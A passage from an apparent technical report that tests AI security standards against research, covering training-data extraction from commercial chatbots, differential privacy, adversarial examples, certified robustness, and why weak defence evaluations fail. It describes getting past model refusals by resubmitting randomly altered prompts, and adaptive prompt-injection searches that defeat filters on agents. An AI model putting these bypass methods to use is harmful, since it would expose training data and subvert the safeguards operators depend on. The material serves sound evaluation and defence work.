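The strongest of those exceptions, reproducing a long passage, is also a leak in its own right. In Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers report tests of four commercial models from August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave:

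| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. For the other two, the researchers had to submit randomly altered versions of it until one got past the safeguards, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk.

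Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers mainly chose books that another model had memorised, according to an earlier study. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue it. Developers have since released newer models, so these percentages may not apply to those now in use. The results still show that safeguards on a deployed model can fail to stop it from revealing its training text.

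GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but its weights may still have contained the rest of the book, since a refusal shows only that one way of asking failed. An assessor who tried a few prompts on the hospital's drafting model and got refusals would learn little about which patient letters it had memorised.

The hospital could run a more systematic test on the letters it used for fine-tuning. The usual method is to take a passage of 100 tokens, give the model the first 50, and count the extraction as successful if the model produces the next 50 exactly. Repeating this for 10,000 passages would give a rate that the hospital could compare between versions. This rate would be a minimum, because chat models often don't continue passages they have memorised.

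### A limit that holds for every attack

Tests like these measure the attacks that somebody thought of. Differential privacy limits all of them at once, by requiring that the training process give nearly the same results whether or not any one record is in the data. Formally, let $M$ be a training algorithm that uses randomness. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

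$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain a particular patient's scan and $D'$ be the same data without it. Choose $S$ to be the set of all models for which the attack says "member" about this patient. Then the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

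$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

Nothing in this argument depends on how the attack works, how many queries it sends, or whether the attacker has the weights.

If the FPR is 0.1% and $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the TPR to 0.27%, so even the best attack would identify fewer than three members in a thousand. With $\varepsilon=8$, the right-hand side is about 298%, which doesn't limit the TPR because no rate can exceed 100%. (Applying the definition with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged gives a slightly better limit of 99.97%.) At this FPR, the right-hand side reaches 100% when $\varepsilon$ is about 6.9, and the bound is no longer useful from there on.

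The inequality also lets an assessor catch a false claim. In the canary test above, the TPR was 5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, so a supplier's claim of $\varepsilon=1$ would be false. A low TPR would not confirm the claim, since a better attack might achieve a higher one.

A large $\varepsilon$ can still protect against the extraction of secrets. Suppose a letter contains a random ten-digit patient number. Someone using a model trained without the letter has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number in one try. If the letter is in the training data and $\varepsilon=8$, the chance is at most about 3 in 10 million, plus $\delta$. A requirement that only said "use differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ of 8 or less" would therefore protect well against this kind of leak but give no useful protection against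 another.

A privacy claim can mislead in two ways. First, $\delta$ may be too large. A program that published each patient's record with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/100{,}000$, yet in an archive of 100,000 patients it would expose one of them on average. So $\delta$ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. Second, the guarantee may apply to each record separately when one patient has several. If the guarantee is $\varepsilon=1$ per scan and a patient has ten scans in the archive, the factor for that patient is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The same problem arises when a text appears in many copies on the web.

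### Private training and its price

Developers can get such a guarantee by changing the training algorithm. An ordinary algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The private version works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ scans from the training data.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each scan in the batch.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. No scan can now pull the weights further than any other.
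4. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each number in the total.
5. Divide by $B$ and use the result to adjust the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

The noise in step 4 has to be large enough to hide the pull of one scan. Unfortunately it also hides some of what the scans have in common. With $d$ weights, the noise in the average gradient has a typical length of

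$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

For a classifier with 10 million weights, batches of 4,000 and $\sigma=1$, the noise in the average gradient has a typical length of $0.79C$. The average gradient itself can't be longer than $C$ and is usually much shorter, because the gradients from different scans point in different directions. Much of each step is therefore random. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out and the classifier still learns, but every step uses up some of the privacy budget. The classifier usually ends up less accurate than one trained the ordinary way.

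The noise interferes most with learning rare diseases. If 500 of the hospital's 100,000 scans show a disease, a batch of 4,000 contains about 20 of them, and their combined effect on the model can be up to 20 times as large as the noise in their common direction. If only five scans show it, most batches contain none, and the effect of a single scan is no larger than the noise. This is hard to avoid, because a classifier that learned a disease from one patient's scan would reveal something about that patient.

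The hospital can reduce the noise by keeping the public base model as it is and training only a small last layer on its own archive. With 2,000 weights instead of 10 million, the noise falls from $0.79C$ to about $0.01C$. The guarantee then covers the hospital's patients but nobody whose scan was in the base model's data. A last layer may also be too small to learn everything that matters in an X-ray. The hospital can best decide by training the classifier with and without the noise and comparing the accuracy for each disease separately, since an average would hide the loss on rare diseases.

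Private training does not prevent copying. The clinic can distil a privately trained classifier as easily as any other, because it wants the classifier's general skill, not any one patient's data.

### What ETSI's two provisions achieve

EN 304 223 deals with these leaks mainly in two places. Provision 5.2.2-2 says that developers who offer an interface to outside customers or collaborators "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". The only control it mentions is an example, a limit on the rate of access. Such a limit is easy to set and to check, but whether it does any good depends on the leak:

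| Leak | Queries in the cases above | Effect of a limit per account |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on answers | Over 16 million, from about 24,000 accounts | Slows copiers who can't open more accounts |
| Weights of the last layer | Up to 20 million for ada | The same |
| Membership of one patient | As few as one | None |
| Most of a book | 52 to 480 requests to continue | Very little |

Rate limits work better for the hospital than for a company that sells access to anyone with a credit card. The hospital has a contract with each partner clinic and knows roughly how many patients each one treats. If a clinic normally sends 40 scans a day and the limit is 100, collecting 20,000 answers would take 200 days, and the clinic can't register as a second clinic to go faster. For a public interface, a standard should require limits on groups of linked accounts and checks on who opens them.

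Since the rate limit is only an example, an assessor could reasonably reject it as the sole control. But ETSI doesn't list the attacks that the controls must mitigate, so a developer could just as reasonably argue that a rate limit is enough. The provision would be clearer if developers had to name a control for each of the three leaks, or explain why a leak doesn't matter for their system.

Provision 5.2.5-4 comes closer to the problem. It says developers "should" evaluate model outputs to ensure that operators and end-users cannot "reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or the training data". This covers recovering weights and training text. It probably also covers working out whether a patient's data was used in training, if that counts as a non-public aspect of the training data. It less clearly covers distillation, because the copier uses only answers that the developer chose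 to give.

The provision is only a recommendation, but making it a requirement as it stands would go too far, because no evaluation can ensure that an attack is impossible. A better requirement would have developers measure and report the following whenever a model learns from personal or confidential data: the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of planted canaries that the test finds, and, for models that write text, the share of sampled passages that the model completes word for word. Developers who claim differential privacy should also state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and what they count as one record. The hospital can produce all of these figures if it plants the canaries before the next monthly retraining.

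## Can robustness to crafted inputs be stated as a number?

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but sets no measurable criterion for doing so. Probably no X-ray classifier complies if it must give the right answer on every crafted input, while almost every classifier complies if it need only be right on some of them. ETSI's provisions on testing do not supply a criterion either, since they require developers to test a system before release but not to reach any particular result.

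An assessor could test a robustness requirement if it specified four things: the test inputs, the changes an attacker may make to them, what the attacker knows and how much computing they may use, and the share of inputs on which the system must still be right. For example, a supplier could claim that its classifier is right on 95% of 2,000 held-out scans, and on 60% of them when an attacker who has the model's weights may change every pixel by up to two grey levels, and the assessor could repeat that test. The 60% figure would not show how well the classifier handles an attacker who covers one corner of the scan with a bright patch.

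### Evasion as a maximisation problem

An attacker may search for the smallest change that fools a classifier, as Carlini and Wagner did against the detectors. For a benchmark it is easier to fix the size of the change and look for the most damaging one. Let $S$ be the set of permitted changes $\delta$. An evasion attack on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ then tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

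where $L$ is the same loss that ordinary training tries to reduce.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the most common limit for CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs:

$$S=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255\}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so each value may move by up to 8 of the 255 levels. Other benchmarks limit the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, which lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

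*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. Nobody can test every change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 levels, there are about $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. Testers instead run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on some of the remaining images.

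The usual attack, projected gradient descent, uses the weights to find a damaging change quickly:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Bring any value that has passed the limit back to it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols,

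$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_w(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{proj}_S$ carries out step 4. Suppose a pixel in an X-ray has level 100, the limit is 8, the step is 2, and a lighter pixel always increases the loss. If the random start leaves this pixel unchanged, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108.

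Such a small shift can matter because the attack shifts all the pixels so that their effects add up. If part of the model computes a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i x_i$, shifting each value by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction changes the sum by $\epsilon\sum_i|a_i|$. With 50,176 pixels, an average $|a_i|$ of 0.01 and $\epsilon=8/255$, the sum changes by almost 16, while shifting a single pixel would change it by about 0.0003. Researchers have proposed several other explanations of adversarial examples and still disagree about which is right.

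### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes this attack part of the training process. The developer looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

the lowest average loss when every image has been changed in the worst permitted way. For each batch of images, the training program runs the attack against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, computes the loss on the attacked images and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next batch faces a new attack, because the weights have changed.

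*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) established this approach. Each adjustment of the weights also changes which $\delta$ is worst, so it isn't obvious that the approach should work. The paper justifies it with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. A real attack finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss still fell consistently in the experiments.

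Madry and colleagues write that their formulation specifies a "concrete security guarantee" against a well-defined class of attackers. This fairly describes the goal, because a classifier that labelled every image correctly even under the worst change in $S$ would resist every attacker who stays within $S$. But training only approaches that goal, and it does not produce a proof that the finished model resists these attackers.

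Adversarial training also takes more compute than ordinary training, nine times as much per step with a ten-step attack, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The hospital could probably afford to train a single classifier this way, but perhaps not to retrain it every month.

### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard included these results for changes of up to 8 levels:

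| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack, best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Combination of a robust and an accurate network (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| Small network with provable robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

The ordinary model does worse under attack than random guessing, which would get 10% right, because the attack steers it towards wrong answers. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the top model still misclassifies 26% of attacked pictures, and these show only ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds, RobustBench lists the leading model at 75.22% accuracy on normal images and 42.66% under attack. Progress on this leaderboard has also stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks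 the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

These scores can fall when someone finds a better attack. The model MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust model, based on the 75.28% score. A supplier could honestly quote the higher figure if it named AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that presents the benchmark, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't simply build models that beat AutoAttack.

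The choice of test images affects the score too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attacked only a quarter of the CIFAR images to save computing time, and got scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. A score of 73.7% on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points. On the hospital's 500 held-out X-rays, the margin would be 3.9 points, so a two-point difference between two suppliers would mean very little.

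### Could more computing close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimated from the data. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing shrinks $E$. Converted to accuracy, this floor means that attacked accuracy levels off at about 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. Their best model had taken a little over $10^{21}$.

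The prediction goes far beyond the range of their experiments, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. They looked for a reason accuracy might have a limit below 100%, and found one in the test itself. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team tried to classify those images and did 25% worse than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

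So some attacked images no longer show the labelled object. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 as invalid because too few of the four judges could recognise it. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had changed the picture so that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Other judges would probably arrive at a different number, because the panel had only three colleagues and GPT-4's answers affected which images counted as invalid.

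This matters for a hospital that copies the limit of 8 levels. If a nodule is only 5 levels brighter than the tissue around it, an attacker can erase it without exceeding the limit. A radiologist would then also report no nodule, but the test would count the same answer from the classifier as a failure. The hospital should have radiologists read a sample of attacked scans before setting a limit, and lower the limit if the findings disappear.

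Invalid images explain only part of the gap, because people still do much better than the networks on the rest. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They generated many images that a network classified as one kind of object, such as a cat, with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many directions those images vary in. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one kind of object vary in about 10 to 20. Images that the network confidently classifies as cats, many of which look like noise to a person, therefore fill nearly the whole space, so any picture of a dog has one close by.

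Among 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts, but the correlation doesn't prove the cause. Even the most robust networks were far from human perception, which makes it less likely that a slightly bigger model will solve the problem.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

There is a simple argument that resistance to attack must sometimes reduce accuracy on ordinary scans. Suppose the outline of a shadow indicates the right diagnosis in 96% of scans, and a faint texture does so in 99%. An attacker can reverse the texture within the permitted limit but can't change the outline. A classifier that relies on the texture is right on 99% of ordinary scans but on none under attack, while one that uses only the outline is right on 96% in both cases. If these are the only two clues, no training method can produce a classifier that is right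 on 99% of ordinary scans and 96% of scans under attack.

Real data need not look like this. People recognise objects in photographs accurately, and most of the small changes that fool ordinary networks don't fool people. So it must be possible to classify most photographs both accurately and robustly, and the loss of accuracy may come from the training methods or a lack of data. The leaderboard gives this view some support, since the top model of 2024 beats Madry and colleagues' model on both normal and attacked images. But it used 300 million synthetic images, and a hospital can't safely generate images of rare diseases on that scale.

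Bunzel measured what has been lost so far in making models robust by comparing 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model of the same design, but where nobody had published a figure for that design, Bunzel used a similar one.

| Images and limit | Robust models | Average accuracy on normal images | Average gap, same or similar design | Average gap, same design only |
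|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The averages include old models, which makes the current accuracy loss look too high. But for many of the ImageNet designs, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipe instead of a later, improved one, which probably makes the loss look too low.

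The combined network in the leaderboard table scores 95.23% on normal images, against 94.78% for the ordinary model, but this comparison understates the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness. The combination includes a second, highly accurate network, and the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data reaches 99.50%. Under attack, the combined network also scores more than five points below the top model.

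*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, among other papers, argues that there is a real trade-off between robustness and the ability to tell classes apart. The figures don't settle whether the trade-off is unavoidable or a limitation of current methods, but they do show that a developer who trains for robustness today should expect to lose accuracy. A standard should therefore require developers to report, together, accuracy on normal inputs, accuracy under attack, and the accuracy of the same design with ordinary training. Bunzel asks researchers to report the comparison with ordinary training routinely. As with private training, the hospital would need the figures for each disease separately.

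Confidence scores may also change. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident when they classify a CIFAR-10 image correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident. If the hospital's software sends every scan below 80% confidence to a second radiologist, it could send nearly all of them when using a robust classifier.

### Proof by adding noise

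A proven level of robustness, unlike a test score, does not fall when attacks improve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to turn any classifier that performs well under random noise into one with certified robustness. They define a certified defence as one that returns a prediction together with a certificate that the prediction is the same for every input within a stated distance of the original.

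Randomised smoothing works by voting. The software makes many copies of an X-ray and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label $A$, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up $B$. No change with a Euclidean length below

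$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal random number is below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$.

The formula works because the noise largely hides a short change. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies of the old and new images are mostly alike, and the probability of $A$ can't fall below

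$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

Similarly, the probability of $B$ can't exceed $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. Setting these two limits equal and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it holds for networks of any size and for attacks not yet invented.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then

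$$R=0.25\times(2.33+2.33)\approx 1.16.$$

This looks generous on a scale where white is 1. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value may move by only

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.0030,$$

or about 0.76 of a grey level. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who shifts every value by one level. It doesn't cover an attacker who turns a single black pixel white either, because that changes three colour values by 1 each, and $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$. In a grey X-ray of the same size, it covers an even shift of 1.3 levels, or one pixel turned from black to white, but not two.

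On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images against changes of length less than 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, alters each colour value by a third of a grey level. The result was still a considerable achievement, because nobody had shown any other certified defence to be feasible on ImageNet.

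A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels, so the classifier has to recognise a nodule in a very noisy image. Less noise preserves more detail but also reduces $R$. The voting also takes time, because the software has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the label "nodule", the software can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all get that label, the radius rises to 1.91, so the hospital would have to run its classifier 100 times as often to increase the radius by just over half.

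A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If nearly every noisy copy of a scan gets the same wrong diagnosis, the formula certifies that diagnosis. A supplier should therefore report certified accuracy, meaning the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies, together with $R$, $\sigma$, the number of copies and the confidence level. An assessor can check all of these by rerunning the software.

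### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, which nearly all of these classifiers are. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the methods. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. AutoAttack scores are closest to the statistical kind. Part 2, a standard from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods. One property it covers is stability, which means that the network's answer stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs.

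A simple formal method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose one unit of the network computes $2a-3b$, and the permitted changes allow $a$ to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between $0.8-0.9=-0.1$ and $1.2-0.3=0.9$. The software repeats this for every unit in every layer. If the lowest possible score for "nodule" is above the highest for every other finding, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen with each layer because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other, so for a large network they often become too wide to prove anything.

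Testing a model with attacks gives an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a proof adds a lower limit. Attacks reduced the accuracy of the small provable network in the leaderboard table to 32.64%, and a formal method proved the right answer for 32.24% of the images. The true figure lies between the two, so no future attack can lower the result by more than 0.4 points. For the top model, the leaderboard lists only an upper limit, 73.71%. But the provable network gets less than half of normal images right, so a hospital would rightly choose the unproven model.

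ISO/IEC 24029 doesn't set a pass mark or specify which range of inputs to use. A supplier could apply Part 2 properly and prove that a classifier is stable when a whole scan gets slightly brighter, but an attacker can change each pixel differently. The proof is evidence of security only if the range covers the changes an attacker could make.

### Changes that a small limit leaves out

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example by a "small perturbation" but gives no unit or maximum for it, so the definition alone isn't enough to state robustness as a number. The definition also seems to exclude changes that are large when measured in pixels but easy for an attacker to make.

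A bright square of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of a 224 by 224 X-ray, and staff might mistake it for a scanner marker. If it turns black pixels white, each pixel changes by 255 levels, far more than the limit of 8, and the whole change has a Euclidean length of 20, which is 17 times the radius of 1.16. Patches need their own limit, such as a maximum area within which the attacker may change pixels in any way.

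Rotation is different again, because a patient who stands slightly crooked produces the same effect. Turning the scan by three degrees moves the middle of each side of the image by about six pixels. A dark pixel at the edge of a rib may become light, so the pixel values change a great deal while the picture looks almost the same. A tester can search rotations almost exhaustively, because trying every angle from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees takes only 201 runs per scan.

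An attacker may also alter the patient or the surroundings without touching the file. Someone could tape a small metal object to a gown, and its image would vary with the patient's position and the exposure. A limit on pixel values can't describe this attack. A tester can put real objects in the scanner and count the wrong answers. But if an object fails to fool the classifier in all 30 placements, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A better-designed object might succeed much more often.

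Text has no grey levels, and a limit on the number of changed words would permit some edits that ought to change the output and forbid many that ought not to. Changing "no nodule" to "a nodule" reverses the meaning by replacing one word, while a careful paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word. For the hospital's letter-writing model, testers could have people check that rewritten letters still mean the same and count how often the draft changes anyway, although this wouldn't cover prompt injection.

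A provider can still include patches and rotations under prEN 18282, because CEN-CENELEC's broader term, model evasion, covers them. The draft also has a heading for identifying the relevant attacks before testing. But a provider who reads only the definition of an adversarial example might run AutoAttack with a limit of 8 levels, report the score and test nothing else. CEN-CENELEC could avoid this by replacing "small perturbation" with a reference to the changes that the provider's threat model permits.

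For the hospital, the result would be a short list of figures instead of a single one:

| Permitted change | How to state the limit | Strongest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | Levels per pixel, or Euclidean length | Certified accuracy; attacked accuracy as an upper bound |
| Patch | Area and position | Accuracy under an attack designed for patches |
| Rotation | Largest angle | Accuracy at the worst angle, from a search in fine steps |
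| Object in the scanner | Size, material and position | Success rate in physical trials, with the number of trials |
| Rewritten letter | Same meaning in the judgement of readers | Share of rewrites that change the draft |

ETSI's standard already has a place for such figures, in provision 5.1.3-2 rather than 5.1.2-2. That provision requires developers to tell system operators about security threats they have identified but cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell end-users. An accuracy of 74% under attack precisely describes an unresolved threat. If the supplier of the X-ray classifier had to report that figure with its limit, and say which kinds of change it had not tested, the hospital could decide which scans a radiologist has to read without seeing the classifier's answer.

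## How should an assessor test a claim of security?

An accuracy of 74% under attack means little if the testers missed an attack that would have cut it to 10%. Suppose a supplier tests its defence $D$ with a list of known attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and let $s(D,a)$ be the share of attempts in which attack $a$ succeeds. The supplier learns the left-hand side of

$$\max_{i\le k}\,s(D,a_i)\ \le\ \max_{a}\,s(D,a),$$

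but the hospital is exposed to the right-hand side, where $a$ can be any attack that someone might think of. The supplier had the list while designing $D$ and could keep adjusting it until none of the listed attacks worked. The right-hand side may still be 100%, because the attacker comes later and can choose an attack to suit $D$, as Carlini and Wagner did with the ten detectors.

### Gradients that point nowhere

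*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were said to withstand attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to work out how each small pixel change affects the loss.

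Rounding an image to 16 grey levels has this effect. Raising a pixel from 100 to 100.1 doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. A tester who stops there reports a robust classifier. Athalye and colleagues got round such steps by keeping them when they ran the classifier and ignoring them when they calculated the gradient. If $q$ is a step that changes the image only slightly and $f$ is the classifier, they used

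$$\nabla_x f(q(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=q(x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong each time but good enough over many repetitions.

Six of the seven defences, without added adversarial training, kept an accuracy of 0% to 9%, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training. One of these, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47%, and the new attacks did not invalidate its claims.

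Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a weak test that an assessor can look for in a supplier's results without running anything. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so an attack that still fails is faulty. Something is also wrong with the test if attackers without access to the model's weights do better than attackers with it, if random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed, or if a much larger limit on the changes doesn't raise the success rate.

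### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test that their inventors described as adaptive, but these tests didn't help much. The NIST taxonomy describes 13 defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke. Their 2020 paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, documents how each one failed.

One defence made the loss jump with every tiny change to the image. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps that changed the images by up to 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

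Another defence added noise to each image and raised an alarm if the classifier's scores shifted too much. It had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either only just misclassified, and so sensitive to noise, or misclassified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues crafted noise-resistant images whose scores matched those of a normal picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

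A third classifier used random numbers and got 5% to 10% of unaltered images wrong on each try. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. At 5% per try, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one wrong answer.

The new attacks used only existing tools and were simpler than the ones the inventors had used. The inventors of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. An assessor who runs only a fixed suite such as AutoAttack should therefore expect to miss some weaknesses.

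### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. Developers tested defences against prompt injection with old injection texts, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes new attacks on 12 defences by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

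Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on scenarios from AgentDojo. A language model wrote an injection text and used the target's responses to improve it over up to 800 queries. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard injection text. The figures are for agents that run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last column.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
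|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
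| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

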